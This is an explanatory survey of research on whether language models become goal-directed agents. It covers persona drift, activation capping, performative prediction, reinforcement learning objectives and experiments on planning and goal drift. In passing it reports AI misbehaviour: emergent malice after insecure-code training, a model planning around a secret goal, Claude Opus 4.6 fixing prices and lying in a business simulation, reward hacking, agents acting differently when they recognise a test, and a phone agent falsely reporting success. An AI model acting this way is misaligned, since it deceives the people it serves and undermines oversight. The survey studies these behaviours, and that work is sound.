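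These conversations were short by current standards. *ContextEcho* (2026) measures drift in long coding sessions, one of which ran to 1,242 turns. It saves the context at 12 points in a session and asks the model 25 test questions from each. Across 23 models on one session and 57 sessions in all, drift was common but varied a great deal between models. The average gaps ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 points on a scale from 0 (the character has drifted) to 3 (it is fully the assistant). So coding may keep a model in character for 15 turns but not for a thousand. The scale measures how much the answers sound like the assistant's, which may not show whether the model has lost track of its task.

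### Does post-training remove the other characters?

Strictly speaking, a simulated character can't disappear for good, because the softmax gives every character's lines a nonzero probability. In practice, what matters is how unlikely those lines become and how much context it takes to make them likely again.

Marks and colleagues start from simulator theory's account of base models and propose that post-training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On the strongest version of this view, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. This would explain why models trained to slip security flaws into code also began to express a wish to harm people, and why the effect went away when the training prompts asked for insecure code. An Assistant that adds flaws unprompted is probably malicious, but if the prompt asks for them, it is only following instructions.

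When Lu and colleagues steered two base models along the Assistant Axis, the models wrote about more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. Post-training therefore seems to have built the Assistant largely from helpful people already described in the training text.

A model trained to act as an assistant can still take on other characters. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about a secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. When they left out the usual chat formatting and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, it wrote what looked like the rest of a programming file, much as a base model might.

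The Bayesian example shows why making a character less likely may give limited protection. Suppose training cuts the deceptive character's starting probability from 1% to one in a million. With the same factor of 50 per slip, two slips at the start of a text would raise a probability of 1% to 96%, and four would raise one in a million to 86%. An attacker needs only about two more slips to offset a starting probability 10,000 times lower, because the factors multiply.

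Post-training can also change how the model predicts text outside the Assistant's turns. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the beginning of a recipe for anthrax, outside any conversation, it always changed the subject. In another test, a user said that a coin flip would decide which of two tasks to offer, and the model had to continue the user's message with the result. It gave 88% probability to the side that led to a task it preferred and 1% to the side that led to a request for help with mass poisoning. Over 50 versions of this test, the base model usually gave the two sides about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected the model's predictions of the user's words, which is hard to explain if post-training only selects a character and leaves the rest of the predictor unchanged.

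### What keeps a character in place

A long record of consistent behaviour helps a character stay the same, as long as the record remains in the context. Requests that suit the character also help. For the Assistant, these are technical questions, editing and practical advice.

Training can also change what a slip suggests about a character. One reader of Nardo's post suggested training on conversations in which the assistant makes small mistakes and then corrects them. In the example with 50 clean turns and one slip, suppose an honest character corrects himself 90% of the time and a deceptive one only 10% of the time. A correction then divides the odds of deception by nine, lowering the probability from 4% to about 0.5%, which would otherwise take more than 40 clean turns. This works only as long as deceptive characters in the training text rarely correct themselves.

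Lu and colleagues tried a more direct method, activation capping. Let $h$ be the hidden state, $v$ the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and $c$ the lowest position allowed on the axis. The program replaces the hidden state with

$$h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - c,\, 0),$$

where $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the current position. If $c$ is 10 and the position is 4, this adds 6 units along the axis. If the position is 12, it changes nothing. They applied the cap in several layers of Qwen and Llama, and it cut harmful replies to prompts that assign a harmful role by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability. They didn't test reasoning models or the largest commercial ones, and one direction probably doesn't capture everything about the Assistant.

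Capping works like a thermostat, in that a program outside the character corrects it whenever it strays too far. This is useful for safety, but it stabilises only how the character speaks and responds. A model can stay polite and helpful for a thousand turns while no longer pursuing its original goal.

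## Does training on outcomes or acting in the world create an agent?

Pretraining never rewards a base model for influencing the text, which is the main reason to think the model has no goal of its own. This could change if a model's outputs affected the text that later models learn from, or if developers rewarded the model for the results of its rollouts. Even without further training, a program that gives the model tools and memory and runs it repeatedly might make it part of an agent.

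### Text as action

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as two ways of reducing prediction error. The brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and when a prediction is wrong, it can change either the prediction or the world. For example, a man who expects a warm room and finds it cold can revise his expectation or close the window. In this theory, goals are predictions that the system doesn't readily revise. A body that predicts a temperature of 37°C shivers when it gets cold instead of lowering its prediction to 35°C.

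Pretraining changes only the model's predictions, because the text is fixed. But *Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that a language model in use also acts on the world. People publish its words, carry out its plans, feed its output into other software and pick up ideas from it. Some of the effects end up in text on the Internet, which a later model may learn from.

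On this account, language models lack good feedback on the effects of their outputs. An animal sees the result of a movement almost at once. In 2023, developers trained a new generation of a model about once a year, and the effects of the old model's outputs mostly didn't reach the new one. Kulveit and colleagues expected this feedback to improve as new models trained on published outputs, as developers fine-tuned models on conversations with users, and perhaps as models began to update continuously. They predicted that models would then learn to change the world to match their predictions.

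A tighter loop between a model's outputs and its training data doesn't obviously create an agent. Suppose a model explains long division with a new analogy, and teachers copy it. The analogy appears in the next training set, so the next model gives it a higher probability. The first model's output has made the world match its predictions better. But log loss rewards the new model for predicting the analogy, not for having spread it, and an equally popular analogy from a human teacher would be reinforced just as much. Over many generations, this process favours text that spreads, much as catchy tunes spread without having goals.

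### Forecasts that change their target

A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. The main example in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) is a bank that considers a borrower risky and charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. This influence alone doesn't make the bank's model an agent. We also need to know whether anything chose the prediction because of its influence.

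Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast of the probability that a bank will suffer a run. If the forecast is below 50%, most customers stay calm and the real chance of a run is 20%. If the forecast is 50% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the real chance is 95%.

| Published forecast | Real chance of a run | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0.92 bits |
| 20% | 20% | 0.72 bits |
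| 50% | 95% | 1.00 bits |
| 95% | 95% | 0.29 bits |

The two fixed points, 20% and 95%, are forecasts that are accurate once the newspaper has published them. If the newspaper starts with a forecast of 5% and trains its model on what happens, the new model forecasts 20%, and further retraining changes nothing. If it starts at 50%, the forecast moves to 95% and stays there. Retraining is thus a dynamical system with two attractors, and the starting forecast determines which one it reaches.

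A forecaster that chose the forecast with the lowest expected loss would publish 95% from any starting point. It would cause a run because a nearly certain run is easier to predict than an unlikely one. Perdomo and colleagues define both cases exactly. Write $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of outcomes when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use, and $\ell$ for the loss. A performatively stable model satisfies

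$$\theta_{S} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{S})}\, \ell(Z; \theta),$$

while a performatively optimal one satisfies

$$\theta_{O} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

The first formula holds the world fixed during minimization, even though the model has already influenced it. In the second, the world changes with each candidate model, so a model can achieve a lower loss by making outcomes easier to predict. Retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is well behaved and the model's influence on the world is weak enough, but otherwise it may never converge.

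Performative predictions can also make themselves false. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, gives the example of estimating a patient's risk of a disease so that doctors can prevent it. The doctors use the forecast for its effect, but the model that produced it doesn't need to have any aim.

The best-scoring forecast in the newspaper example is accurate. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best-scoring forecast is usually inaccurate when influence varies smoothly. In the paper's version of the bank run, the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The forecast with the lowest expected log loss, by the paper's formula, is about 97%, and publishing it makes the actual chance of a run about 94%. Exaggerating makes the forecast slightly less accurate but the run more certain,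 which lowers the expected loss from 0.47 bits at the 90% fixed point to 0.36. If there are only two outcomes and the influence is bounded, a specially designed score can make the exaggeration arbitrarily small. No score can guarantee this for more than two outcomes, and a next-token prediction has tens of thousands.

The training procedure matters as much as the score. Oesterheld and colleagues find that repeated retraining and several related methods end at or near fixed points. The incentive to manipulate applies to a forecaster that already accounts for its own influence and searches for the best score.

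Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that the training data don't determine whether a language model would become such a forecaster. The model's predictions never influenced the historical text it learned from, so training rewards neither accounting for their influence nor ignoring it. If traders asked the model for a stock's price next year and acted on the answer, it might predict a fall that came true because the prediction led them to sell.

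This could happen even if the model was myopic, meaning that it optimized only the accuracy of its current prediction and didn't sacrifice early predictions to make later ones easier. It would still have an incentive to predict an outcome that the prediction itself made very likely. Hubinger and colleagues worry about this because predictable worlds aren't generally good ones. For example, dead people are easier to predict than living ones. They suggest asking the model what would happen if nobody saw its prediction, although the model might infer odd things from such an unusual situation.

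They assume only that models might maximize accuracy in this way, not that they will. To do so, a model would have to represent its own output as a cause and compare the effects of different outputs, and pretraining rewards neither. Feedback through the world makes manipulation possible, but the model would need another reason to manipulate.

### Rewarding whole rollouts

Reinforcement learning can provide that reason. Log loss asks the network to minimize

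$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D} \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is a text from the training data $D$. A typical objective for post-training asks it to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[R(y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $y$ is a rollout from the model itself and $R(y)$ is the reward for the rollout. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

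The reward usually arrives only at the end of a reply, but training has to change the probabilities of single tokens, as *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) points out. Leaving out the penalty, the simplest method changes the parameters in the direction

$$R(y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}).$$

This makes every token in a successful rollout more likely, including those that contributed nothing. But useless tokens also appear in unsuccessful rollouts, so over many rollouts the tokens that tend to lead to reward gain the most.

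Suppose a program scores stories from the model that follows "Rain" with "fell" 70% of the time and "stopped" 30% of the time. The program gives one point to any story that ends with a picnic, which happens in 80% of stories in which the rain stopped and 10% of those in which it fell.

| Probability of "stopped" | Average log loss on this token | Chance of a picnic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.88 bits | 31% |
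| 0.9 | 2.37 bits | 73% |

The first row has the lower log loss, and the second has the higher reward. Janus's argument about pretraining relied on no later context depending on the network's probabilities. Here every later context depends on them, so training now encourages the steering that pretraining discouraged. It makes the word "stopped" more likely because of what tends to happen several sentences later.

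Training a model to produce a result doesn't guarantee that the model pursues that result. A model rewarded for stories that lead to a picnic might have learned to aim for picnics, or only to write "stopped" after "Rain". Both earn the same reward as long as picnics need dry weather.

### New aims or existing characters?

With the KL penalty, we can calculate the ideal result of training. The best possible model gives each text the probability

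$$p^*(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

If $\beta = 0.5$, every picnic story becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to other stories. The chance of a picnic rises from 31% to 77%, and the probability of "stopped" rises from 0.3 to 0.62. But the relative probability of any two picnic stories doesn't change. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the model's distribution over stories approaches the original model's distribution conditional on the story ending with a picnic.

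For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues treat reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a possible way to condition a predictor, much like prompting, though they are unsure how well this describes models trained on human feedback. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* similarly describes this training as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution. On this view, the reward selects an author who likes picnics from among the authors the model could already imitate.

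The formula permits much larger changes than the word "redistributing" implies, because the softmax gives every text some probability. With $\beta = 0.05$, a reward of one point makes a text about 485 million times as likely relative to texts with no reward. If only one kind of behaviour earned that reward, and it started with a probability of one in a billion, it would end up in about a third of rollouts. It would be odd to call this selecting an existing character. In practice, training can only reinforce rollouts that the model produces, so it would have to reach such rare behaviour through intermediate steps.

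Experiments on misaligned models support the selection view. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang et al. (2026) investigated why models trained to write insecure code turn malicious in other contexts. They compared the models' internal activations before and after fine-tuning, using a tool that breaks activations down into simpler features. A "toxic persona" feature controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. Marks and colleagues report that this feature also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so the fine-tuning seems to have strengthened something the model had already learned. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

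Changes to pretraining can also affect the assistant. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the eventual assistant behave worse, and adding more descriptions of well-behaved ones made it behave better. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes using this effect deliberately, by adding short first-person reflections from a character with specified values to ordinary documents during pretraining. Post-training then only has to attach the assistant to that character, instead of creating a new one.

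*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that models trained with rewards that a program can check were much less sensitive to prompts assigning them a persona than models trained on demonstrations or on other models' outputs. This is harder to explain if post-training only selects a character, because one would then expect a prompt to be able to select another. Reward training may instead build a way of reaching correct answers that works whichever character the prompt describes, or it may just make one competent character so likely that a short prompt can't displace it. The finding concerns performance on tasks, so it gives little information about whether the models acquired new aims.

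Marks and colleagues think many but not all features survive post-training, and warn that features learned during post-training may be harder to interpret. If so, researchers would mostly find the older features and underestimate how much post-training added. Marks and colleagues leave open whether all of an assistant's agency belongs to its character. The possibilities range from a network that has no aims and runs the character as an operating system runs a program, to one that has its own aims and plays the character only to serve them.

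Claude Opus 4.6, told to run a simulated business for maximum profit, fixed prices with competitors and lied to get better deals. The model may have been playing a ruthless business owner, a character common in books and news reports. Reward training might equally have taught it to pursue whatever result a prompt specifies. The evidence that training selects a character learned in pretraining is strongest for traits such as malice and sycophancy, and weaker for persistence in working towards a result. A model could well have inherited its personality from pretraining and learned its persistence from rewards.

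### Tools, memory and repeated calls

A surrounding program can give a model tools, saved notes and many chances to act without changing its parameters. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that the resulting systems aren't normal agents because they lack a stable identity. An agent, they say, must be distinguishable from its surroundings, remain the same agent during a task, be recognisable from one run to the next, and not contradict itself. They trace the failure to four properties of language models:

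- The network keeps no record of earlier calls.
- Sampling makes its outputs vary.
- Small changes in wording can have large effects.
- Everything it receives from the world reaches it as tokens.

Memory doesn't solve the problem, in their view, because saved notes only add context, and the network's output can still contradict them. Memory also makes it unclear whether there is one agent or two when two systems use the same model with partly shared notes, or when one system switches between sets of notes. Tool use leaves a log of actions, but the system still selects tools through the same unpredictable text generation.

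The network retains nothing between calls, but the system can, because its state includes its context and files, just as the state of the sampling loop includes the whole text. Whether the system keeps its goal then depends largely on how the program handles memory. Suppose each call rewrites a summary of the task, with a 1% chance of losing the goal for good. After 100 calls, there is a 37% chance that the summary still contains the goal. If each call instead rereads the user's original instructions, with a 1% chance of misreading them, an error affects only that call, so the hundredth call still has a 99% chance of getting the goal right.

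Perrier and Bennett consider the objection that identity doesn't matter if the system works. They answer that people persist however anyone describes them, and that companies persist because of reliable legal practices. But the company example also supports the objection, because a company's staff can all change while contracts and written procedures keep it working towards the same results. A tool-using system's files could play a similar part. Perrier and Bennett accept that the importance of these problems is largely an empirical question, and propose measuring each system's stability.

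### Success on long tasks

Systems with no stable identity should have trouble with long tasks, in which each step depends on earlier ones. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from the nonprofit evaluator METR, provides some evidence. It estimates each system's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the system is predicted to complete half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A long task is one connected problem, not a thousand separate one-hour problems. A typical example is debugging a complicated program, where each repair reveals another fault and the solver has to remember what it has already tried.

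*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, estimated OpenAI's o3 to have a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. By May 2026, the tasks were becoming too short to measure the newest systems. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

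METR also reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a system using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result only 3% of the time. So the result depended much more on the task than on random sampling, even though the runs presumably differed in many of their tokens. These runs don't test sensitivity to wording, however, because they repeat the same task.

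The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a system can work unsupervised. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR found that systems did worse on messier work and when judges assessed the quality of the whole result. The human times come from people new to the task, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can do what an experienced employee does in a day. Horizons also vary widely between fields.

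Success on long tasks is evidence that a system can keep track of a result and recover from setbacks. It doesn't show whether the system is pursuing the result its users want or only a passing score, so METR checks runs for reward hacking, in which a system gets the score without doing the task properly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the main motive for unsanctioned actions by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 seemed to be understanding how an automated scorer worked.

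## Which experiments would show that a language model acts as an agent?

Suppose a language model keeps producing text that gets a door open. The text may have fallen into a pattern that happens to open doors, or the model may be portraying a character who wants the door open. The model might also favour text that is easy to predict, if open doors lead to such text. Or the system may have a goal of its own, which persists whoever is speaking and whatever the prompt requests. A tester could tell these explanations apart by intervening:

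| Explanation | Tester blocks the usual route | Tester swaps the effects of two actions | Tester swaps the character | Tester offers more predictable input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process with attractors only | Repeats the old action | Repeats the old action | Ignores what the new character wants | Shows no preference for it |
| Predictor that writes agent-like characters | Tries another route if the character would | Switches actions if the character would | Pursues the new character's goal | Takes it only if the character would |
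| Predictor that seeks easy predictions | Takes whichever route leads to easier text | Switches if the other action now leads to easier text | Still favours easier text | Takes it, even against the character's interests |
| System with its own goals | Tries another route to its goal | Switches actions to get the same outcome | Pursues the same outcome as before | Takes it only if it helps with the goal |

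Experimenters can rule out a mere attractor by blocking the model's route to a goal or swapping the effects of its actions. They have to change the character the model is playing to tell whether the goal belongs to that character or to the system itself. Most experiments so far have given a post-trained model one goal and made it harder to reach, so they mainly test whether the behavior is just an attractor.

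### Does a model use its full ability?

A model that does badly at a task may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two with this score:

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{result at full ability} - \text{random result}}$$

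MacDermott and colleagues' score measures how well a goal predicts behaviour, while this one measures how much of its ability a model applies to a goal. A model with little ability can therefore still score 1 if it uses all the ability it has.

In one task, the model was given three to five blocks and had to stack two of them into the tallest tower it could. The blocks were 5 to 10 cm tall, and each measurement had a typical error of 10%, but the model could measure as often as it liked. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how accurately the model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how tall its towers would be with that accuracy. Suppose random pairs average 15.0 cm, the simulated towers average 16.8 cm, and the model's actual towers average 16.2 cm. The model has then gained 1.2 cm over random choice, out of the 1.8 cm its measuring skill would allow, so its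 score is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025, and most fell short of 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building without doing so. Four of its five readings were between 9.65 and 11.32 cm, a range that measurement error alone could easily produce.

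Another task blocked the route to the goal. The model had to stack 15 blocks, but the tower collapsed at a preset height. The model could then rebuild or give up. Models that scored higher elsewhere generally rebuilt more, though the Gemini models didn't fit this pattern. Rebuilding is evidence against a mere attractor only if the model isn't stuck in a loop. Some weaker models did get stuck repeating the measurement command, and counting measurements alone would have scored this as determination.

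Everitt and colleagues tested only goals stated in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep replies short, so a model that stops measuring early might be trying to keep its reply short rather than build the tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. A predictor portraying a diligent or lazy worker would respond the same way.

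Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, navigate grids with walls. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. A fixed habit such as "go right, then up" would have failed in many of these versions.

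When a door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key that opened it. After the researchers removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, some of the behaviour that looked purposeful was a habit learned from the training text.

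They also trained a separate program to decode a rough map of the grid from the model's activations. On average, 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map, which suggests that some failures came from a bad map rather than a lack of purpose. But in an open grid two of the four moves are often equally good, so a wrong move can easily match a slightly wrong map by luck, which weakens this evidence. Altering one layer's activations just before the answer also didn't change the model's moves. Causal evidence from other models is a little better. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying a belief that Llama or Gemma hadn't acted on shifted the model's decision towards that belief.

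### Coherent preferences

An agent with goals should rank outcomes fairly consistently. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, calls preferences coherent if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two outcomes, the system prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. A utility function can represent such preferences. To maximize expected utility, the system must also value a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. If A is worth 10 and C is worth 0, an even chance of either should be worth 5.

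In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated this kind of measurement with seven post-trained models. They fitted a ranking to some of each model's choices and used it to predict the others, with an average accuracy of 94%. In three of the four subject areas, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, so favouring larger numbers would produce some of this consistency. But accuracy was 92% in the fourth area, political policies.

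Coherence alone is a weak sign of agency. A program that always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet has perfectly coherent preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model answers with one token, the softmax has exactly the form of a standard economic model of choice, with the logits as utilities. This would be true even of a model that chose by position on the page. The models also rarely preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, which is more informative because tossing a coin for each of the three questions would produce such a cycle a quarter of the time.

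However, the same models' choices depended on where an option appeared and which other options were offered. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options. Describing the same choice in a different setting changed the share of long-term answers by more than 20 percentage points for some models and barely changed it for others. People's choices depend on framing too, so this doesn't rule out preferences, but a utility function fitted to one wording may not describe the model's choices under another.

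Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the preferred outcomes motivate the models. They asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They promised the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first | Cases with a clear effect |
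|---|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Strong plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models did better work when the prompt pleaded with them, and the judges could tell, but even an offer to save 1,000 lives had no effect. The models may not have believed the promise, but they did respond to some sponsors, doing worse work when the prize would fund something harmful. So a ranking can predict a model's answers very well without giving the model any reason to work harder. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models of the time or any base models.

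### Planning ahead

Rhyming couplets are useful for studying planning because a poet who wants to end a line on "rabbit" has to choose earlier words that lead up to it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) describes a 2025 case study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in which Claude settled on the final word of a line before writing the rest of the line.

Other researchers have since looked for the same thing in open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports internal features that represent the sound at the end of a couplet's first line. When the researchers suppressed these features and amplified those for a different sound, Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters tended to end the second line with the new rhyme. The researchers intervened before the model had written any of the second line, so the model must have been using information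 about the rhyme from the start.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) found this information concentrated at the last word of the first line and the line break after it. In ordinary text, information about a coming word instead decreases with distance from that word. The concentration at the line break appeared only in larger models, but a different study, *What's the plan?* (2026), found some signs of planning in even the smallest models it tested.

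Researchers have also compared planning in base and post-trained models. *What's the plan?* reports that measures of planning rise with instruction tuning (post-training a model to follow instructions). *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) compared two versions of Gemma-2-2B on programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version could solve. The base version solved every task on which the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which it had planned. On one of these 13, both versions planned towards the right formula, but the base version also had a competing plan that led to a wrong one. It solved the task when the researchers suppressed the competing plan. Post-training may therefore partly select among plans that the base model already forms, though 13 tasks are very few.

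None of this shows that a model has its own goals, because pretraining rewards this kind of preparation. Poets plan their rhymes, so a model that predicts poetry well should represent those plans.

In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) examined how a model keeps track of a goal while working towards it. They gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a post-trained programming model, short lists of tasks to code in order. They found 122 attention heads, the separate units of the network's attention mechanism, whose output identified the next task. They could decode a correct description of a task three tokens before its code began over 90% of the time. When they copied the heads' output from a Python program into an unfinished C++ program, the model performed the same task in C++ in up to 96% of cases. A repetition loop could not do the same task with different tokens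 in this way.

Sen Sharma and colleagues then made a wider set of 250 attention heads read the task list from a different prompt. The model switched to the other prompt's next task about 94% of the time. This suggests that the model keeps looking up its goal in the prompt instead of carrying it from token to token. Whether this counts as having a goal depends on whether a goal must be a single lasting state. People often reread their instructions too. But the researchers also note that models of this size don't reliably persist when they meet an unexpected obstacle.

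### Keeping a goal under pressure

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, had models manage a simulated investment fund. Their instructions were to maximize profit, but stakeholders sent messages urging them to reduce emissions. Over 30 rounds, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept almost entirely to maximizing profit.

The result changed when the models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted from the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. The instructions were the same as before, so the record of GPT-4o-mini's choices had overridden them. In a similar simulation of a hospital's emergency queue, most models returned to the original goal.

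In another test, a model pursued profit for 15 rounds before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to say that the goal was low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although Claude usually switched when allowed to reason first. Keeping the old goal doesn't by itself show that a model is an agent, because a model that merely continues the pattern in its context would do the same. A tester could check for this by giving the model the new instructions without the record of the first 15 rounds.

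Some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly only when told explicitly that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

Small distractions can also end a task early. In a case from *AndroidReality* (2026), the phone-operating model GUI-Owl-7B was supposed to turn the screen brightness to maximum. It opened the right panel, dismissed a message notification, ended up back on the home screen and reported success. When a second program compared the screen with the task, the system returned to the slider and finished. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026) proposes testing this more systematically by interrupting a navigation task with another one and checking whether the system resumes the first.

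*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gives the best hint of goals that don't come from the prompt. In tests with three models, coding agents readily dropped instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but resisted pressure to give up security or privacy. A model that just gave in to pressure would have drifted equally toward and away from these values. Tests of coding assistants alone can't show whether the values belong to the trained Assistant character or to the system as a whole.

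### Do models make their own text easier to predict?

The natural way to test whether a model steers towards easy text is to measure the entropy of its next-token distribution, which is the log loss the model expects on the next token. If entropy falls as the model writes, one might conclude that it is steering.

But entropy can fall without any steering. Suppose a text comes from one of two writers, each equally likely. One writes A 90% of the time and B otherwise, while the other writes each half the time. At first, a perfect predictor gives A a probability of 0.7, and the entropy of its prediction is 0.88 bits. As the text grows, the predictor identifies the writer, and the entropy settles at 0.47 bits for the first writer or 1 bit for the second, an average of 0.73 bits.

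Low temperatures strengthen the effect. A greedy sampler always picks A, so the text soon looks like the first writer's work and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits every time. The sampler makes the text predictable, and the network only updates its predictions correctly based on that text.

Asvin G. and Lindsey measured entropy in long rollouts from the base model Llama-3.1-70B, with 20 rollouts at each temperature. Entropy fell at low temperatures and rose at high ones, but stayed roughly flat at a temperature of 1. This is mild evidence against a preference for easy text.

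A more direct test would find places where human writers continue with either easy or difficult text, and compare the model's probabilities with how often writers choose each. In the earlier rain example, writers choose "stopped" about 30% of the time, so a model with no preference for easy text would give it a probability of about 30%. If, over many such cases, the model consistently gave words that lead to easy text a higher probability than the rate at which writers choose them, that would be evidence of steering. No test of this kind seems to have been published.

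Post-trained models produce text that they can predict with very little uncertainty. The post-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text. It also predicted its own replies with more certainty than other models' replies to the same questions, while the base version showed almost no difference. In checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, this gap was absent from the base model. It appeared in the assistant's turns after training on demonstrations, spread to text outside those turns after training on preferences, and grew after training on rewards.

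*Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found a similar pattern in models trained on human feedback. Compared with base models, they predicted their own text with more certainty and human text with slightly less. The paper suggests that such models follow implicit blueprints, which make long replies easier to structure.

This needn't mean that the models value predictability, because rewards narrow a model's choices anyway. In the picnic example, rewarding picnics raises the probability of "stopped" from 0.3 to 0.9, which lowers the entropy of that choice from 0.88 to 0.47 bits as a side effect. A predictor that sought text that is easy to predict should also choose predictable input from elsewhere, such as messages from a dull correspondent over those from an interesting one, even when this makes its task harder.

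### Three confounds

In most of these experiments, the tester states the goal in the prompt, so a model that works around an obstacle has shown only that it can pursue a goal it was given. This is a serious concern because Sen Sharma and colleagues could redirect the model just by changing what it read in the task list. Testers can leave the goal out, or assign opposite goals equally often and check whether the model still favors one.

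Training text is also full of people who plan, persist and find ways around obstacles. A predictor can reproduce this behavior without having their aims. It may also reproduce habits that don't suit the task, as GPT-OSS-20B seems to have done with the useless key. Invented commands and unfamiliar settings make it harder for a model to copy a solution, but it can still portray a character who works one out, so testers also have to change the character.

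A model that recognises a test may behave the way the tester seems to want. Menon and colleagues saw signs of this in some transcripts, and suggest it might explain why several models followed a user's latest request over their original instructions, perhaps to show flexibility. This could hide a goal the model has or make it appear to have one it lacks. Testers can compare the model's behaviour in realistic and openly artificial trials, and ask it in a separate conversation whether the text of each trial looks like a test.

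### An experiment to separate the four explanations

Each trial could be a log from a records office with two invented commands, "velk" and "sorn". One locks a file of strangers' medical records and the other unlocks it. Earlier entries show what each command does, and that one result is always followed by a repetitive status report and the other by varied news items, which a separate program supplies. A clerk states whether he wants the file locked or unlocked, and the model writes his next command.

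The tester varies four things independently:

- which command locks the file
- whether the clerk wants it locked
- which result brings the repetitive text
- whether the first command works, or fails and leaves only a longer route to either result

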